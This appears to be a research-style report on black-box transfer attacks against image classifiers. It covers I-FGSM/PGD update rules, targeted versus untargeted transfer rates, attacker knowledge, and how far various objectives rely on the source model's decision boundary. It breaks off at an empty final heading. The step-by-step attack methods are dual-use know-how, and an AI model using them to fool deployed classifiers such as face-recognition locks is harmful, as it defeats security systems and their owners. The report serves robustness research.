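# Source-model design for black-box transfer attacks: does avoiding the source model's decision boundary help?

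## Black-box transfer attacks: the setting and the terms

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and researchers have known since the early 2010s that a change too small for a person to notice can make such a network return the wrong label. Finding that change normally requires access to the network's internals. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead works out the change on a network they do hold, the source model (which many papers call the surrogate or the substitute), and then shows the altered picture to a network they cannot inspect, the target model. The attack succeeds if the target model also mislabels the picture.

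How often that happens depends heavily on what the attacker optimises on the source model, and on this choice researchers disagree.

### Adversarial examples and how far they may stray

The altered picture is an adversarial example. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designed to make a model err. The definition depends on intent, so an adversarial example can fail. It therefore makes sense to measure the share of a batch that succeeds, which is sometimes close to zero in transfer attacks.

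Research on transfer nearly always requires the change to be small, although that definition does not. A slightly changed photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, so nobody has to label it again. The limit on the change is called the perturbation budget, written ε. It usually caps the change to any single pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale, so with ε = 16 each red, green and blue value may move up or down by at most 16 levels. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) kept most of its experiments at or below 16 because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all. Goodfellow calls this setup a toy game that is good for basic research because it is clear and hard, but does not model a real security problem.

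An untargeted attack seeks any wrong label, while a targeted attack seeks a specific wrong label chosen in advance, called the target class. The target class is unrelated to the target model. Someone trying to get past a face-recognition lock needs a targeted attack, because the lock opens only if it mistakes them for an authorized user.

### From class scores to an update rule

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit $z_i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

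$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Cross-entropy measures how badly the classifier does on a picture $x$ with label $y$, and is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives that label, $J(x,y) = -\log p_y$. For example, if a classifier gives a picture the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck, the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and under 1%, and the cross-entropy for "cat" is 0.13. If a small change to the picture shifts the logits to 3.5, 4 and 0, "dog" becomes the most likely label at 62%, and the cross-entropy for "cat" rises to 0.99. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise it.

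A network has many layers before the logits, and each one computes new numbers from the output of the layer below. These intermediate values are the network's internal features. An attacker can also build an objective from them, for instance by moving a cat picture's features closer to those of a truck picture, but still does this by changing the pixels.

Backpropagation, which is used to train the network, also gives the gradient of $J$ with respect to the picture. For each pixel value, the gradient shows whether raising it would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took only the sign of each entry and moved every value by the full ε in that direction, in a single step. They used a linear score to explain why this does so much damage. If the score has $n$ inputs and its weights have average size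 $m$, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\epsilon m n$. The effect on the score grows with $n$, even though no input changes by more than ε, and a typical input picture has about 150,000 values.

Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step with a smaller stride. The result, the iterative fast gradient sign method or I-FGSM, is the basic attack of the field:

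$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{\, x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\big) \big\}$$

Here $x$ is the clean picture, $x_t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, and $y$ is the correct label. The term $\nabla_x J(x_t,y)$ is the gradient of the loss on the source model, and sign reduces each of its entries to plus or minus one. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each value moves per step. Clip keeps each value within ε of the clean picture and within the 0 to 255 range. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the target class and changes the plus sign before $\alpha$ to a minus, so the attack lowers the loss for that class.

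Kurakin and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ and, for ε = 16, twenty steps. They chose twenty by rule of thumb, as enough steps to reach the edge of the budget but few enough to limit computation. Because they were attacking a network whose weights they had, their choice doesn't show how many steps a transfer attack needs.

The other common name is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the same loop from a random point within the budget instead of from the clean picture. They tried 100,000 random starts around each of several pictures and found that the final losses for a given picture were close together. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, call the name a poor one because I-FGSM also follows the gradient and projects. Usage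 is still loose, and Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, use the name PGD for a loop that starts from the clean picture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) still uses PGD, running it on a surrogate from a random start and returning the best picture found along the way.

### One attack from start to finish

Suppose an attacker wants an image classifier to label a photograph of a cat "fire truck". The attacker has a copy of VGG19, a fairly old convolutional network. The target is ResNet-152, a deeper network of a different design, whose internals the attacker cannot inspect. Both networks learned the same 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This shared task is part of the setting, and *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) makes it a condition of transfer.

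The attacker sets ε = 16, runs the cat picture through VGG19 and computes the cross-entropy for "fire truck", which is high. Backpropagation gives the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels. The attacker moves every pixel value one level in the direction that lowers the loss, clips the result so that each value stays valid and within 16 levels of the original, and runs the new picture through VGG19 again. After twenty rounds, VGG19 very probably labels the picture a fire truck, while a person sees a cat under faint noise. The attacker then runs the finished picture through ResNet-152 once, with no access to that network's gradient and no chance to revise the picture.

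Researchers repeat this over hundreds or thousands of pictures, since one picture proves little. The plain transfer rate is the share of all perturbed pictures that achieve the goal on the target model. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a "fooling rate", which is calculated only over pictures that had already fooled the source model, so it can be higher for the same experiment. Awad and colleagues report the target model's remaining accuracy, where lower means better transfer.

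The attack just described transfers poorly. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) ran targeted PGD on VGG19 and reached the target class on VGG19 itself for 95.67% of pictures. The success rate was 0.20% on ResNet-152 and no higher than 0.31% on any of four unseen networks. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. They ran the competing attacks, including PGD, at default settings, so these figures reflect how PGD was commonly used and may understate what its update rule can do.

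Untargeted attacks succeed far more often than targeted ones. Awad and colleagues used an untargeted momentum-based attack at ε = 16, which reduced the target models' accuracy to 32.88% on average over 32 pairs of ordinarily trained source and target models. This result is not directly comparable with those of Naseer and colleagues, who used a different attack and different networks, but Naseer and colleagues also call the targeted task significantly harder.

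### How transfer came to light

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network assign it to another class. For every network they studied, they found changes that were hard to see. (Goodfellow recalls that Battista Biggio and colleagues found gradient-based attacks at about the same time, and published first.) They then tested the altered pictures on other networks to see whether the changes were accidents of one training run, as one would expect of changes so finely tuned.

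On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial images made on one small network fooled a narrower one 20.3% of the time. Images made on the narrower network fooled the first 6.6% of the time. Larger random noise fooled neither network. Across all pairs of six models, the rate ranged from 2% to 87.1%.

In their second experiment, they split the 60,000 training digits into halves and trained a network of the same design on each, so the two shared no training images. Adversarial images made on the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for noise of similar size. When they enlarged the same perturbations from an average size of about 0.06 to 0.1, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. A search for the smallest change stops as soon as the image crosses the source model's decision boundary, the set of inputs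 at which a classifier's two highest class scores are equal. This suggests that the second network's boundary often lay a little further out in roughly the same direction. The networks were small and trained only on digits, though, and any wrong answer counted as a success, so the result concerns untargeted transfer.

Defenders took an interest in transfer attacks for two reasons. First, these attacks show that keeping a model's weights secret does not keep it safe. Second, they help test defences. Some defences deprive the attacker of a useful gradient but leave the decision boundary roughly where it was, a problem called gradient masking. Such a model appears robust under PGD but misclassifies adversarial examples made on an undefended network, so a transfer attack can reveal the masking. Against a defence that does move the boundary, transfer attacks are weaker than direct ones. Mądry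 and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples made from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and it kept 46% accuracy against their strongest direct attack and 64% against transfer. Awad and colleagues want defenders to also measure how well a model serves as a source model for someone else's attacks.

### Other attacks under the same name

"Black box" covers several situations, and Goodfellow asks authors to specify which one they mean. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and runs PGD on it directly. In a query attack, the attacker lacks the weights but can send inputs to the target and observe its output. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) fooled networks this way in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, starting by changing randomly chosen pixels and observing the output. The US standards agency NIST (2025) associates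 black-box evasion, its term for fooling a deployed model from outside, with this query access. Awad and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who sends no queries while making the image. This report uses that last, strict sense to define a transfer attack.

A hybrid of the two is easy to confuse with a pure transfer attack. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) queried a remote classifier for labels, trained a local network on the answers, and used that network to choose further inputs to query. They then computed adversarial examples on the local network, and the remote classifier, a network hosted by MetaMind, misclassified 84.24% of them. The final step is a transfer, but the source model is not independent of the target, because Papernot and colleagues built it to approximate the target's decision boundaries. They attribute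 the attack's success to this similarity.

An attacker who cannot query the target can still choose the source model and what to optimise on it. The update rule uses the source model's own class score, but the attack has to fool the target, and optimising that score too heavily may exploit quirks that no other network has. This leaves open what the attacker should optimise on the source model when the target is unknown.

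Naseer and colleagues blamed class scores for the poor transfer of existing targeted attacks. They wrote that these methods depend on "class-boundary information that changes from one model to another". Their alternative is to perturb images so that, as a group, they resemble images of the target class. The fall from 95.67% to a fraction of one percent is consistent with their explanation, but it could also result from too few attack steps, an unsuitable loss function, or a poor choice of source model.

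## What the attacker does not know about the target

VGG19 and ResNet-152 were both trained on ImageNet, so the attacker who used one against the other lacked only the target's weights and design. Researchers use "black-box" both for this setting and for an attack on a company's model whose training data and labels no outsider has seen. A transfer rate measured between two ImageNet classifiers may poorly predict how often an attack on such a model succeeds.

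### Degrees of ignorance

In the mildest case, the attacker lacks only the target's weights. They train their own copy of the target's architecture on the same training data, so the two networks differ only because of randomness in training. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, used the same architecture for source and target in all their experiments because many products reuse a few standard networks. They add that companies often publish what type of model they use but rarely share their labelled data.

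An unknown architecture is a little stricter. VGG19 against ResNet-152 is an example, and most published transfer rates come from tests of this kind.

The attacker may also not know how the owner trained or defended the target. For example, the owner may have trained it on adversarial examples, or may filter each picture before the network processes it. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of black-box attacks, reports that with a large enough budget almost every attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time against ordinary models. Against an adversarially trained model, the success rates of the best and worst attacks tested differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Knowledge of the defence doesn't fit neatly into an order of strictness, since an attacker can know the data and labels exactly and still be wrong about the defence.

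An attacker who doesn't know the target's training data may still have a sample from the same distribution. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes a "no-box" setting in which the attacker has such a sample but can't query the target. The experiment with two halves of MNIST was close to this. The attack is harder if the attacker must collect pictures from a different source.

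The attacker may not know the target's label set either. Richards and colleagues give the example of a hospital system that grades pain from facial expressions. A patient seeking drugs might want to fool the system, but can't query it and can't be sure of its labels, because medicine has many competing definitions of pain. Labels also vary among antivirus products. Each product sorts malicious programs into its own list of families, which changes as new families appear.

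In the most extreme case, the source and target models share neither data nor labels. Inkawhich and colleagues came close to this by using ImageNet classifiers to attack models trained on Places365, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The two datasets have only about ten classes in common.

### Taking away the shared data and labels

*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) argues that most work on transfer relies on knowledge a real attacker would not have. It lists eighteen published attacks, and in nearly every case researchers tested the attack on source and target models with the same training data and the same labels. The exceptions on training data are the early work of Szegedy and colleagues and the query-trained substitute of Papernot and colleagues.

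To measure how much this knowledge helps an attacker, they searched Flickr and Google for ImageNet's class names and downloaded about two million pictures. They picked 25 classes, removed irrelevant pictures by hand, and trained source models on 2, 14 or all 25 classes. They then trained a generator, a network that outputs perturbations, to fool several source models at once. The targets were three public ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNet-V2. For comparison, they repeated the attack with public ImageNet classifiers as source models, so that the source and target models shared data and all 1,000 classes. The table gives the average fall in the targets' accuracy, in percentage points.

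| Source models | 14 classes, downloaded pictures | 25 classes, downloaded pictures | 1,000 classes, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 40.33 | 53.89 | 57.80 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 54.71 | 57.13 | 67.50 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.02 | 58.11 | 71.93 |

Replacing ImageNet source models with 25-class ones weakens the attack by 4 to 14 points. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that shared knowledge makes transfer look easier than it is. That seems right, although most of the attack's effect remained without it. With only two classes, the three-model ensemble in the first row still lowered the targets' accuracy by 33.63 points.

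The comparison can't show which piece of knowledge mattered, because the data and the number of classes changed together. The ImageNet source models had also learned forty times as many classes, so they may simply have been better sources for the attack. More classes did not always help, since 14 classes beat 25 in the last row. The attacker also kept some advantages: 15 of the 25 classes are ImageNet's own, the attacks covered only six classes, and every target had a closely related model among the source models.

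Richards and colleagues separately varied how many training images and how many classes the source and target models shared. They gave each model half of the available training images and increased the overlap in stages, from little or none to complete. They then ran an untargeted PGD attack for 1,000 steps and recorded how far the target's accuracy fell.

More overlap with the target did not always mean more success. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, success correlated positively with shared data (0.81) but weakly and negatively with shared classes (−0.31). On CIFAR-10 the signs were reversed, at −0.43 for data and 0.66 for classes. Richards and colleagues say they have no explanation. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the two larger datasets, results also varied more from run to run as the number of shared classes fell, so an attacker with one attempt would have trouble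 predicting the outcome. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, nearly five times the usual 16/255, so the patterns are more informative than the success rates.

The proposed remedy, masked PGD, is relevant to the question of class boundaries because it keeps the attack from depending on any single convenient class, such as a second breed of dog. At each step, it hides a random selection of the source model's logits, computes the perturbation, and averages the result over 100 such selections. With this method, success became almost independent of how many classes the two models shared, and rose steadily with shared data. The attacker mainly gains predictability, and the attack takes a hundred times the computation.

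A targeted attack has a further problem when the label sets differ, because the source model may lack the class the attacker wants the target to predict. Inkawhich and colleagues use one of the source model's classes as a proxy. To find it, they run ordinary pictures from the source model's classes through the target and note which labels it returns. If a target without a "lizard" class tends to label lizards "snake", then pushing a picture towards "lizard" on the source model may make the target label it "snake". This takes some queries, though they think an attacker could often guess the pairs.

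One experiment grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broad categories and gave 15 to the source models and the other 15 to the target models. When attacks aimed for the source class "small vehicle" as a proxy for the target class "large vehicle", an attack on the source model's internal features succeeded 65.3% of the time and an attack on its class scores 6.2%. Random guessing among 15 labels would succeed 6.7% of the time. In a transfer from ImageNet to Places365, aiming for "mountain tent" produced "campsite" in 59.5% of cases with the feature attack and 2.0% with the class-score attack.

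Inkawhich and colleagues think the feature-level attack does better because the source model's exact boundaries are irrelevant to a target model with different classes. The result fits that view, but both attacks ran for only ten steps, which may have limited the class-score attack. The high success rates also come from hand-picked pairs, and some of those failed. Using "boat" as a proxy for "large vehicle" worked 2.1% of the time. Success also varied with the starting picture, and the lizard-to-snake attack worked on 84% of monkey pictures but 32% of clothing pictures.

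### Why ImageNet transfer rates are a poor guide to other models

Whether an attack counts as a success depends partly on the target's labels. ImageNet has over 110 dog breeds, so an untargeted attack can succeed by changing the prediction from one terrier breed to another. A model with a single "dog" label would still be correct, even if the perturbation affected it just as strongly. The number of labels also matters for targeted attacks, because a 6% success rate is no better than chance with 15 classes but well above chance with 1,000.

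Jalwana and colleagues argue that two networks trained well on the same images learn similar representations of them, whatever their weights. They state this as a lemma but support it with a short informal argument, so it is better read as a hypothesis. If it holds, a transfer test between two ImageNet models partly measures the effect of their shared training data, which would be absent if the target were trained on hospital photographs.

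Subtracting a fixed amount from the ImageNet rate is unlikely to give a reliable estimate for other datasets. Richards and colleagues found that the effect of overlap changed direction even between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are very similar. There is even less evidence outside photography. Suya and colleagues note that little evidence shows that a ranking of attacks on image classifiers would help in choosing an attack on a malware classifier.

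### Comparisons on unequal terms

Suya and colleagues sorted 164 attacks published up to 2023 by their assumptions about whether the attacker can query the target beforehand, what the target returns, how closely the attacker's data matches the target's, and how much data the attacker has. Most work on attacks without queries assumes that the attacker's data comes from the same distribution as the target's. They found no attack designed for someone with plenty of data from a different distribution, although anyone with an internet connection could be in that position.

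An attacker who downloads a public ImageNet classifier may not have any ImageNet images, but the classifier was trained on them. Suya and colleagues therefore classify such attacks by the data used to train the source model.

Unequal assumptions can also determine which attack looks better. Suya and colleagues give the example of ODS-RGF, a query attack that uses source models to choose its queries. Its designers had compared it with Square Attack, which uses no source models. In a rerun with four source models available, ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average and Square Attack 2,317. Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack access to the same four models. It first tried adversarial examples made on them and queried further only where those failed. Its average fell to 117 queries, with a success rate of 100%, against 97.7% for ODS-RGF. The original comparison had therefore mostly measured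 the benefit of having source models.

The same thing can happen in comparisons of pure transfer attacks if a new method gets a larger ensemble or better-matched data than the others. Suya and colleagues also criticise fixed iteration counts and tests so easy that every attack succeeds.

### No guarantee of success

A transfer attack can fail on every image, and the attacker has no sure way to tell in advance. Success on the source model is a poor predictor of success on the target. In the runs by Suya and colleagues, source success reached 100% almost immediately, even where target success was low. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) observe in *Contract And Conquer* that known black-box attacks generally offer no guarantee, and they propose an attack that does under certain conditions.

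Their method starts from one picture $x$ that the target labels correctly. It gets the target's labels for about 300 pictures similar to $x$ and trains a small source model on them. It then computes an adversarial example $z_1$ on that model, within a distance $\delta$ of $x$, and tests it on the target. If the attack fails, the method adds $z_1$ and the target's label for it to the training data, retrains the source model, and searches for a new candidate near $z_1$. Each step from one candidate to the next can be at most $t$ times as long as the step before it, where $t$ is just under one.

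The guarantee follows from this shrinking. Suppose the source model always agrees with the target on the pictures it has trained on, with a margin of at least $\kappa$ (half the gap between its two highest class probabilities), and that its outputs change no faster than a rate $\gamma$. Once two successive candidates are closer than $\kappa/\gamma$, the source model must give both the same label. It has already learned the target's label for the earlier candidate. If the newer one fools the source model, the target must therefore have mislabelled the earlier one. The number of rounds this takes is at most about

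$$\frac{\ln(\delta\gamma/\kappa)}{\ln(1/t)}$$

Chistyakova and Pautov used $t = 0.99$. If $\delta\gamma/\kappa$ were 10, for instance, the bound would be about 230 rounds.

Much depends on the condition that the attack on the source model succeeds in every round. Some targets have no adversarial example within $\delta$ of the picture, and for them this condition must eventually fail, because no method can find one. Chistyakova and Pautov say this is the assumption they most want to weaken.

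The method needs considerable access. On ImageNet it used about 490 queries per picture, including about 300 for the first batch of labels, and it drew its pictures from the same dataset as the target's. By the definition used here it is a hybrid attack, like that of Papernot and colleagues. It succeeded on all 100 test pictures against ResNet-50 when the target returned only labels, but so did all the rival query attacks, which have no guarantee. Its perturbations were smaller than theirs, although the largest pixel change still averaged 0.153, or about 39 levels out of 255. That is more than 0.125, the stated starting value of $\delta$, so the reported numbers do not quite fit the procedure.

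### Reading the transfer rates that follow

- Check what source and target had in common: training pictures, labels, family of architecture.
- Note whether the target had ordinary or adversarial training, and any other defence.
- For a targeted attack, compare the rate with random guessing over the target's labels.
- Look at which pictures count. Some papers drop those the target already got wrong, or those that failed on the source model.
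- Look for hidden queries, for example to match classes or to choose when to stop.
- Before accepting that one objective beats another, make sure both had the same source models, data and budget, and enough steps.

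## What it means to rely on a decision boundary

Naseer and colleagues attribute poor transfer to "class-boundary information", but it is not obvious which attacks use such information. An attack that stops as soon as the source model's prediction changes clearly does. For other attacks, including the one Naseer and colleagues propose, the answer depends on what counts as using a boundary.

### Boundaries and margins

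Take the cat picture with logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, define the logit margin of a class $y$ as its lead over the strongest competitor:

$$m_y(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x)$$

For "cat" the logit margin is 2. The classifier answers "cat" exactly when this number is positive, and the decision boundary lies where it is zero. The distance from a picture to the boundary is a separate quantity, the input margin:

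$$R(x) = \min_{\hat{x}} \|\hat{x} - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad m_y(\hat{x}) = 0$$

If the norm is the largest change to any pixel value, an untargeted attack on this classifier can succeed only if the budget ε is larger than $R(x)$. A targeted attack must also make the logit margin of "fire truck" positive, and the boundary nearest to a cat picture is probably the one with some other animal class.

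A big lead in logits does not guarantee a big distance in pixels. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, estimate the distance to the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ by treating the network as linear near the picture:

$$d_{ij}(x) \approx \frac{|z_i(x) - z_j(x)|}{\|\nabla_x z_i(x) - \nabla_x z_j(x)\|_1}$$

The denominator is how fast the gap closes when every pixel value moves in the worst direction. If a gap of 2 closes by 0.5 per pixel level, the boundary is about 4 levels away. A second network might have a gap of 10 that closes by 5 per level, which puts its boundary only 2 levels away. Nobody can compute the exact distance for a deep network, so researchers estimate it by attacking the network. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses DeepFool, an attack that repeats this kind of linear estimate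 until the label changes.

A margin can also be measured at any hidden layer. The layers above it turn its output into logits, so Elsayed and colleagues substitute that output for $x$ and measure the distance to the decision boundary in that layer's space. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) likewise distinguishes margins in output scores, input space and hidden representations. An attack on hidden features therefore operates in a space with its own class boundaries, and whether it uses them depends on its objective.

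### The target's boundary always decides the outcome

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) gives a short proof that an altered picture $x'$ fools a target that labels the clean picture $x$ correctly if and only if $x$ and $x'$ lie on different sides of one of the target's boundaries. This follows directly from what it means to change a label, and it holds for any method of producing $x'$, including random noise. The proof is about where an attack succeeds, which is easy to confuse with how the attacker searches.

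Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer depends solely on the boundaries of both models. The source model's boundary matters because they count only pictures that have fooled the source model. The plain transfer rate doesn't depend on that boundary even in this way, since a picture that fails to fool the source model can still fool the target.

An attack relies on the source model's decision boundary if the boundary's position influences which perturbation the attacker finds. As a thought experiment, suppose we moved the source model's boundaries, left everything else about the model unchanged, and ran the attack again. If the perturbation came out the same, the attack did not rely on where the boundaries were.

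### Not the same as a decision-based attack

In a decision-based attack, a type of query attack, the attacker sees only the target's labels and uses them to approximate its decision boundary (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*). In a score-based attack, the target also returns probabilities, which the attacker uses to estimate a gradient. Decision-based attacks often take tens of thousands of very similar queries, a pattern defenders can look for. One existing defence flags accounts that send many pictures for which the target's two highest probabilities are nearly equal.

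A decision-based attack relies heavily on the target model's decision boundary. Naseer and colleagues' argument does not apply to it, because the boundary that guides the search also determines whether the attack succeeds.

We also can't tell from an algorithm's name whether an attack relies on the source model's boundary. HopSkipJump is a well-known decision-based attack that moves along the boundary of the model it queries. Katzir and Elovici ran a version of it on their own source model, a network for handwritten digits, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on 100 other networks. This use makes it a transfer attack, and one that relies on the source model's boundary about as strongly as an attack can.

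Some attacks use the decision boundaries of both the source model and the target. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) searches for the direction in which the target's boundary is closest, and uses a source model to guide the search. A direction that leads to the chosen class on the target may lead to a different class on the source model. The method therefore follows the direction to slightly beyond the distance measured on the target, and uses whatever wrong label the source model gives there as the class to aim for on the source model.

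### Four grades of reliance

Attacks that stop at the source model's decision boundary, such as the smallest-change search of Szegedy and colleagues, rely on it most, because the boundary determines where the altered picture ends up.

Class-score attacks follow the gradient of the source model's logits or probabilities and may go well past the boundary. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, still depends on the boundaries in a precise way. Let $h$ be the features just before the last layer, so that each logit is $z_i = W_i \cdot h + b_i$, where $W_i$ is the weight vector of class $i$ and $b_i$ a constant. For a target class $t$, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, derive

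$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial h} = -\sum_i p_i\,(W_t - W_i)$$

In the space of these features, the boundary between $t$ and $i$ is flat, and $W_t - W_i$ is the direction perpendicular to it. Lowering the loss therefore pushes the features straight across the source model's boundaries, with each boundary weighted by the probability of the competing class. For a cat picture that the source model rates 88% cat and 12% dog, nearly all the push is across the boundary between cat and fire truck. (Backpropagation then has to translate this push into pixel changes, which distorts it.)

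The weights also change as the attack progresses. As the target class's logit rises above the others, the other classes' probabilities approach zero and their terms vanish. *S$^4$ST* (2024) makes the same point with an equivalent formula. With only two classes, a logit lead of 20 leaves the other class a probability of about two in a billion. Weng and colleagues tracked 50 images on a ResNet-50 source model and found that the logit margin rose quickly for a few iterations and then levelled off.

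An attack can target hidden features instead of class scores. If the source model was trained on labels, this is the labelled-feature grade. Such an attack passes the thought experiment because replacing every layer above the chosen one could redraw all the class boundaries without changing the perturbation. Labels still shaped the features, since training adjusted the lower layers to help separate the same classes. This indirect influence is probably greater when the chosen layer is closer to the output.

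In the weakest grade, label-free, the source model learned its features from unlabelled images and has no classes, so the attack has no class boundary to rely on.

### The logit objective

*On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) proposes maximising the target class's logit with the loss $-z_t$. This loss uses a class score but doesn't compare classes. Its gradient with respect to $h$ is $-W_t$ at every step, so it doesn't involve any other class's weights.

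In the thought experiment, the logit objective behaves quite differently from cross-entropy. Subtracting 5 from the logit of every class except "fire truck" enlarges the fire-truck region and moves its boundaries, but the logit attack takes exactly the same steps. Adding the same function of the picture to all 1,000 logits leaves every label, probability and boundary unchanged, but it changes the logit attack's gradient. The logit objective is therefore a class-score attack that does not use the position of the boundary.

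The objective does use $W_t$, which the source model learned by telling fire trucks apart from everything else, so the boundary still has some influence. But the objective doesn't limit the other classes' logits, and Weng and colleagues observed that these rose considerably too.

Zhao and colleagues report that the logit attack transfers better than cross-entropy. Naseer and colleagues object to iterative attacks that rely on "classification score information", and the logit attack does rely on it, so the result is hard to reconcile with their claim read broadly. The result is compatible with a narrower reading, in which the problem is specifically that boundaries differ between models, because the logit attack largely avoids that problem.

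Weng and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, treating the source model's boundary as a usable guide provided the attack goes far enough beyond it. They want the attack to keep widening the source model's logit margin so that the image also crosses the boundaries of models the attacker can't see. One of their remedies divides all logits by the current gap between the top two, which puts the source model's margin directly into the objective.

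### Small classifiers on hidden layers

In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) cut the source model off at a hidden layer and train a small network on that layer's output to estimate the probability that a picture shows one class, such as a fire truck. Their Feature Distribution Attack (FDA) then changes the picture to raise this probability. They stress that the features it uses "do not implicitly describe these exact boundaries", meaning the source model's decision boundaries.

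That is correct for any layer below the output, and the attack passes the thought experiment. But the small classifier, which Inkawhich and colleagues trained on labelled ImageNet pictures, also has a boundary, at a probability of one half. Together, the truncated source model and the small classifier form a new classifier, and FDA follows its class score. This classifier's boundary is between fire trucks and everything else, instead of among 1,000 classes. FDA belongs in the labelled-feature grade with respect to the source model, but it still involves a class boundary.

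The depth of the layer also matters here. The deepest layer they tried was the logit layer, where the small classifier works from the source model's own class scores, so the attack is again a class-score attack. A later version, FDA+xent, adds the source model's cross-entropy to the objective and so belongs to both grades. The same group's older Activation Attack is a purer example of the labelled-feature grade, because it moves hidden features towards those of a single image of the target class and needs no extra classifier.

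### Matching distributions

Naseer and colleagues' method, TTP, trains a generator to perturb images so that the source model's outputs on them resemble its outputs on real images of the target class. They write that it works "without the need of classification boundary information", but whether this is true depends on the source model.

If the source model is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the outputs in question are its 1,000 class scores. TTP applies softmax to them and compares the results using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Write $q$ for the probabilities on a real fire truck and $p$ for those on the perturbed picture. One of the two terms in the main loss is

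$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_j q_j \log \frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

If the source model were certain about the real fire truck, $q$ would be 1 for that class and 0 elsewhere, and this term would reduce to the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_t$. In practice, the model also assigns a little probability to related classes, such as other large vehicles, and TTP's loss is lower when the perturbed picture reproduces this pattern too.

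This version is therefore a class-score attack. It uses more boundary information than the logit objective, because the probabilities determine the difference between every pair of logits, which is the source model's margin between those two classes. The main success rates in Naseer et al. come from source models of this kind. So when TTP beats GAP and CDA, two earlier generator attacks that use forms of cross-entropy on the same source models, the gain can't come from giving up class scores. It may come from a richer description of the target class or from other parts of the training.

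Naseer and colleagues also ran TTP with MoCo, a model that learns from unlabelled pictures. TTP then matches general features, and the source model has no class boundary to rely on. The attacker still needs pictures of the target class, such as fire trucks, and Naseer and colleagues took 1,300 per class from ImageNet. They discarded the labels, but choosing pictures of one class is a form of labelling. The attack therefore uses information about the target class, but not about where the source model would separate it from other classes. This makes the MoCo version the best direct test of their claim, although changing the source model also changes which features the attack works on.

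### Similarity to a class name

An image-text model has one encoder for pictures and another for text, trained on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. It can classify a picture without further training by picking the class name whose vector is closest to the picture's. The similarity between a picture's vector and the vector for "fire truck" is therefore the model's score for that class, and an attack that moves the picture's vector towards that text raises the class score, even though it may look like a feature-level attack.

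Weng and colleagues use the same form with ordinary classifiers when they maximise the cosine similarity between $h$ and $W_t$. In an image-text model, the vector of the class name serves as $W_t$. As with the logit objective, raising the similarity to one name involves no comparison with other names. Boundaries don't exist until someone supplies those other names, and they move whenever the list changes. If the attack also lowers the similarity to another name, such as "cat", it compares the two names and relies on the boundary between them.

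An attacker can also move the vector towards that of another picture. This is a feature-level attack on features learned from captions. Captions carry much of the information that labels do but have no fixed list of classes, so the attack falls between the labelled-feature and label-free grades.

### Where each method falls

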